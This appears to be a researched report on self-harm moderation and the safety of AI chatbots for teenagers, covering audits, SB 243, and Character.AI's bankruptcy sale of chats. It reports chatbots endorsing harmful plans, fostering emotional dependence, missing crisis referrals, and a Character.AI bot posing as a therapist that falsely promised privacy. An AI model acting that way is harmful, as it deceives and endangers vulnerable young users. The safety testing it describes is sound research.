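| Why the post was censored or removed | Had experienced this | Of those, found it harmful or extremely harmful | Of those, found it helpful or extremely helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | 12.2% | 59.1% | 8.5% |
| Visible healed scars | 21.1% | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| Recovery, raising awareness or positive mental health | 21.1% | 86.9% | 2.5% |

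The finding that removal harmed about 90% of people is about pictures of healed scars. In focus groups before the survey, young people described platforms putting warnings on prom pictures because scars were visible. A girl who posts such a picture is not writing about self-harm, but the warning signals to her and everyone she knows that her arms are unsuitable for viewing. Removing posts about self-harm itself had a less one-sided effect, and about a third of those affected called it neither helpful nor harmful.

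All these answers come from the people who posted. A 14-year-old who never saw a picture because a platform removed it cannot report that this helped her, so the survey can show the harms of removal much better than its benefits.

Platforms could reduce some of the drawbacks of removing a post without showing it to anyone else. Most respondents (84.6%) wanted to be able to keep a removed post for themselves, which would matter to those who use an account as a diary. This would not address Lavis and Winter's objection that removal prevents others from replying. Clearer explanations would also help. Of the 523 people whose accounts had been suspended over self-harm content, only about a third had received a clear reason, and about three quarters found the suspension harmful.

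Banning a hashtag can also push a community to other hashtags on the same platform. In 2016, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues published a study of 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promoted eating disorders. After Instagram restricted some of their hashtags, users switched to altered versions, which became more elaborate over time. Posts with the altered hashtags attracted more participation and support, and their other tags expressed more vulnerability and self-harm.

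The ban may not have made anyone worse. The people who followed a community to new hashtags were probably its most committed members, while the less committed may have drifted away, which would be a success. But moderators and anyone offering help had a harder time finding those who remained.

In the Swansea survey, about a third of respondents (34.0%) had contacted a professional service that a platform suggested. Four in five said they would be more likely to accept help by text or online message than by phone. Interviewees in Britain complained about seeing American phone numbers.

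Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to keep content that encourages self-harm away from children, and in December 2025 Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social networks. The 2022 survey predates both restrictions. Marchant and colleagues point to concerns about the evidence behind bans for under-16s.

### An audit of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It applies settings, instructions to the model and automatic filters to accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August. It repeated the same prompts after the launch, sending more than 4,000 in total.

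Some of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused explicit sexual role play, and *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that it generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. But after the launch, it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safer.

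OpenAI replied that the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. It said its own larger data showed that ChatGPT had displayed helpline information to under-18s more often during the test period. This does not answer the criticism. If more teenagers wrote about crises, ChatGPT could show more helpline numbers even if it still failed to show one to a quarter of those who needed it.

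The audit relied on testers to decide when a referral was warranted, and other people might have decided differently. Repeating the prompts makes the comparison fairer, but OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT in other ways during those weeks, so the teen mode may not have caused every difference. A missed referral may also matter more as a sign that the chatbot didn't recognise someone was in danger than because the phone number was missing.

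ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, says that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose services it evaluates. The institute says it has full editorial independence. Such a severe rating seems unlikely to reflect a wish to please a funder, but Common Sense Media is also an advocacy group with a long-standing interest in stricter protections for children.

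### Tests with simulated teenagers

Academic researchers have tested a wider range of products by posing as teenagers to chatbots. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, presented ten therapy and companion bots with three fictional distressed teenagers who proposed harmful or unwise plans. The bots endorsed the plan in 19 of 60 cases, and none opposed every plan. Some of the plans, such as dropping out of school, would worry a parent without being a crisis, and a chatbot built to be supportive may be most likely to approve these.

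*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* covered 25 chatbots. All ten general-purpose assistants had a published policy on self-harm content, compared with seven of the 15 companion chatbots. A policy suggests that someone at the company has considered the problem, but it does not guarantee a good reply.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, compared chatbots' actual replies to simulated users moving from suicidal thoughts towards planning, and found a similar gap. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 warning signs per trial, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose models. However, Grok 4.3, a general-purpose model, was in the most harmful group with the companion apps, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were clearly safer.

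Chatbots seem to have become significantly better at responding when a simulated young person states suicidal intent outright, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. But teenagers often hint instead, and a chatbot then has to ask questions. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, two chatbots gave fictional teenagers friendly, sensible-sounding advice about eating and weight without asking for more information.

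The most detailed of these tests, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. Twelve clinicians helped to write the scenarios and the safety criteria. One language model played the teenager, and another judged the chatbots' replies. At certain points, the researchers copied a conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as accepting help in one and refusing it in another. Because the copies were identical up to that point, the researchers could trace later differences to the teenager's behaviour.

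They also ran every conversation with and without a hidden instruction that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence.

| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | About 52% | About 52% |
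| Responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

An instruction can apparently stop a chatbot from acting like a devoted friend much more easily than it can make the chatbot recognize danger and respond well. The figures in the last two rows also count responses that missed a sign or failed to ask about immediate safety, so they don't mean that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm in most conversations. More lenient criteria would give lower figures.

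The teenager's behaviour also mattered. Without the instruction, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager objected to a limit. When the teenager turned down outside help, more than 90% of the chatbots became more likely to encourage emotional dependence. This is worrying because someone who refuses to talk to anyone else is the most likely to end up with a chatbot as her only confidant.

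Mock and colleagues tested the models through the interfaces that software developers use. The consumer apps add their own filters and alerts, so they could fail less often. The simulated teenager was also an approximation. Clinicians rated it "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments.

### What California's law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was among the first American laws on companion chatbots. It defines them by their ability to meet a user's social needs over many interactions, so it may also cover some general-purpose products. Companies must maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the procedure must include crisis referrals. Starting in July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue.

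| Safeguard | Required by SB 243? | How anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | No, but extra duties apply if the company knows a user is a minor | Test accounts |
| Parental alerts | No | Test accounts |
| Break reminders | Yes, for known minors, at least every three hours | OpenAI's usage figures, without a comparison group |
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | Yes, for known minors at the same interval, and for anyone who might reasonably be misled | Related experiments, mostly with adults |
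| Limits on friend-like language | No, though companies must take steps against some sexual content for minors | Simulated conversations and test accounts |
| Excluding minors | No, but companies must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | No published test of the effect on teenagers |

None of these tests measured whether a safeguard reduces self-harm. The annual reports will not show this either, because they count referrals without tracking what happened to the people who received them.

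### Age prediction

Most of the other protections for teenagers depend on the company knowing which users are teenagers. In the study of 25 chatbots, only nine had any procedure for verifying age, although 13 set their minimum age at 18.

OpenAI estimates a user's age with a model based on how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they discuss and the age they gave. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered some of its test accounts as adults and used them over many days. ChatGPT never moved these accounts into the teen version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users have some extra protection in the meantime.

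Both positions are reasonable up to a point. People joke or lie about their age, and an adult who is wrongly put in the teen version may have to prove who they are. A tester's account may also differ from a real 13-year-old's, since the tester writes during office hours and doesn't ask for help with homework. But two weeks is a long time for someone who has just opened an account because she wants to hurt herself. It would be safer to apply the stronger protections as soon as a user says she is 13, and remove them later if the other signals suggest an adult.

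SB 243 gives companies little incentive to find out, because its special protections for minors apply only when the company knows the user's age.

### Parental alerts

A parent who links an account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can receive a notification if OpenAI detects signs that the teenager may be in danger. Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that trained reviewers decide whether to contact the parent, and that the warning does not include the conversation.

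The Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts for more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, although its testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, sometimes for up to an hour. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute suspects alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI says much of this testing happened before the parent and teenage accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.

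Another test can help decide between these explanations. Brinsa describes how the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, linked four pairs of accounts in October 2026 and waited at least a day before testing them. The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents had received no alert five days after testing ended.

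A delay in linking the accounts is unlikely to explain the two missing alerts, since the accounts had been connected for a day. The two alerts that did arrive are evidence against the institute's theory, because those accounts were new. With only four pairs of accounts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the difference was due to the country, the reviewers or chance. But a parent would be unwise to assume that a teenager is fine because no alert has arrived.

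Even a reliable alert might have drawbacks. Mock and colleagues note that adolescents often fear their parents will be notified if they tell a provider about their problems. A boy who learns that ChatGPT may contact his mother could stop mentioning self-harm, or switch to an account she doesn't know about. But his mother might also be relieved to find out and handle it well, which many people who fear being a burden don't expect. No published study appears to have examined what teenagers or parents do after an alert.

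OpenAI also has to know when not to contact a parent. An alert could increase the danger to a teenager whose parent is violent, and the company's reviewers may have only the chat to judge by.

### Break reminders

SB 243's reminder must appear at least every three hours during continuing use. By OpenAI's count, very few teenagers use ChatGPT for that long without stopping, so a reminder shown only every three hours would miss almost all of them, including a teenager who writes to a chatbot for 40 minutes at one in the morning.

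A company can show break reminders more often. OpenAI's figures on how many teenagers take a break after a reminder have no comparison group, but the company could create one simply and with little risk by randomly withholding the reminder from some users. It would also be useful to know what teenagers did next. A break to sleep is good for someone who has been chatting until 2 am, but someone in the middle of describing an urge to self-harm may need the conversation to continue, or a person to take over.

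Parents can also set Quiet Hours, during which their teenager cannot use ChatGPT. This protects sleep more firmly than a reminder does, but it removes the chatbot when a teenager is least likely to find anyone else awake.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

The same three-hour notice must tell minors that they are talking to an AI. New York's law on AI companions requires a similar reminder for users of all ages. The reasoning is that people who forget they are talking to software will trust it too much or become too attached.

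Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, have argued that reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person could do harm. Most people who confide in a chatbot already know this. If someone feels that nobody else cares about them, the reminder may deepen the loneliness that led them to the chatbot, which could be dangerous if they are thinking about suicide.

The first half of this argument has good support. The teenagers whose Reddit posts Namvarpour and colleagues analysed grew attached to characters they knew to be artificial. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling replies as AI did not make people less swayed by agreement. Reminding users of something they already know probably won't do much to prevent attachment.

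There is less evidence for the second half. No published trial appears to have measured how isolated teenagers feel after seeing these reminders. Some might find them reassuring, since one reason people confide in a chatbot is that no human is listening. The wording and timing probably matter a great deal. A line at the top of the screen is easier to ignore than an interruption just after someone has written that she can't go on.

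Reminders that a chatbot is software are more clearly useful when the chatbot claims to be a person. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and told testers that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". A reminder would correct the false impression that the therapist is human, but not the false promise of privacy.

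### Limits on friend-like language

OpenAI's rules for under-18s prohibit ChatGPT from talking romantically, fostering emotional dependence, or presenting itself as conscious or as having feelings. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. These restrictions are meant for those teenagers, since chatbots rarely become affectionate with someone who asks only about schoolwork.

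Mock and colleagues' results suggest that companies could do better, since a single instruction cut failures on emotional dependence by nearly three quarters. The benefit to teenagers is less certain, because most adolescents in the experiment on conversational style preferred a chatbot that talked like a friend. If ChatGPT becomes cold, some teenagers may move to companion apps, which did worse in the Singapore tests.

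A chatbot can follow the rule and still be kind and patient. It can ask a girl how the talk with her sister went without saying that it missed her. But the rule doesn't prevent it from agreeing with everything she says about her friends.

### Excluding minors

In late 2025, while facing several lawsuits, Character.AI went furthest by barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as saying it took "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than its competitors'.

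Losing access probably did little harm to a teenager who had just started using the app, and may have prevented a habit. It was more sudden a loss for one who had talked to the same character every night for a year, similar to the losses that distressed users after updates. Some teenagers may have turned to friends or to a service with weaker safeguards, and others may have given a false age. No published study appears to have followed them, so nobody knows which response was most common.

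Excluding minors did not remove what they had already written. The company still held those conversations when it ran out of money.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the privacy of old chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and property. It then offered its platform, Character.AI, for sale, including users' accounts and conversations. On November 14, it selected Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the first bidder, one day after the LLC was formed.

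Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports from court filings that the data for sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, about a tenth of them registered to minors. The data also included IP addresses, location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections, nor did it limit how the buyer could use the data. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the deal depended on a court order allowing the transfer of the chats without further consent from users.

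The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The buyer would have had no obligation to honour requests to delete data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a statement from Oregon's Department of Justice. North Carolina's attorney general, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), says the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data and advise the court.

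On December 2, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the company with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that accounts and chat histories will move to the buyer so that people can keep using them, and that this is not a sale to a data broker. Under-18 users' accounts and data will not transfer. Disney won a licence to some of the company's technology in the same sale process. Neither deal was final as of December 5. A court hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month.

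The company can transfer adults' chat histories in the bankruptcy if the court approves, but it says it will not transfer those of minors. That exclusion is a considerable improvement on the terms the states opposed, but it may not protect everyone who confided in a character as a teenager. Someone who wrote about self-harm at 16 and has since turned 18 may now count as an adult, and so may a 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth. The states' objection covered chats that people wrote as minors, whereas the company's statement refers to the accounts of users under 18. The statement also doesn't cover what will happen to the minors' data that is not transferred.

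Therapists have professional and legal duties of confidentiality, with exceptions for serious danger. A companion chatbot has no such duties of its own, even if it promises secrecy, and a teenager's conversations with it are records that belong to a business that can be sold. Self-harm forums can also be sold, but their members know that other people are reading and often leave out identifying details. Teenagers have less reason to be careful in a chat that feels private. SB 243 regulates how companion chatbots treat their users but does not directly address what happens to the conversations when a company is sold.
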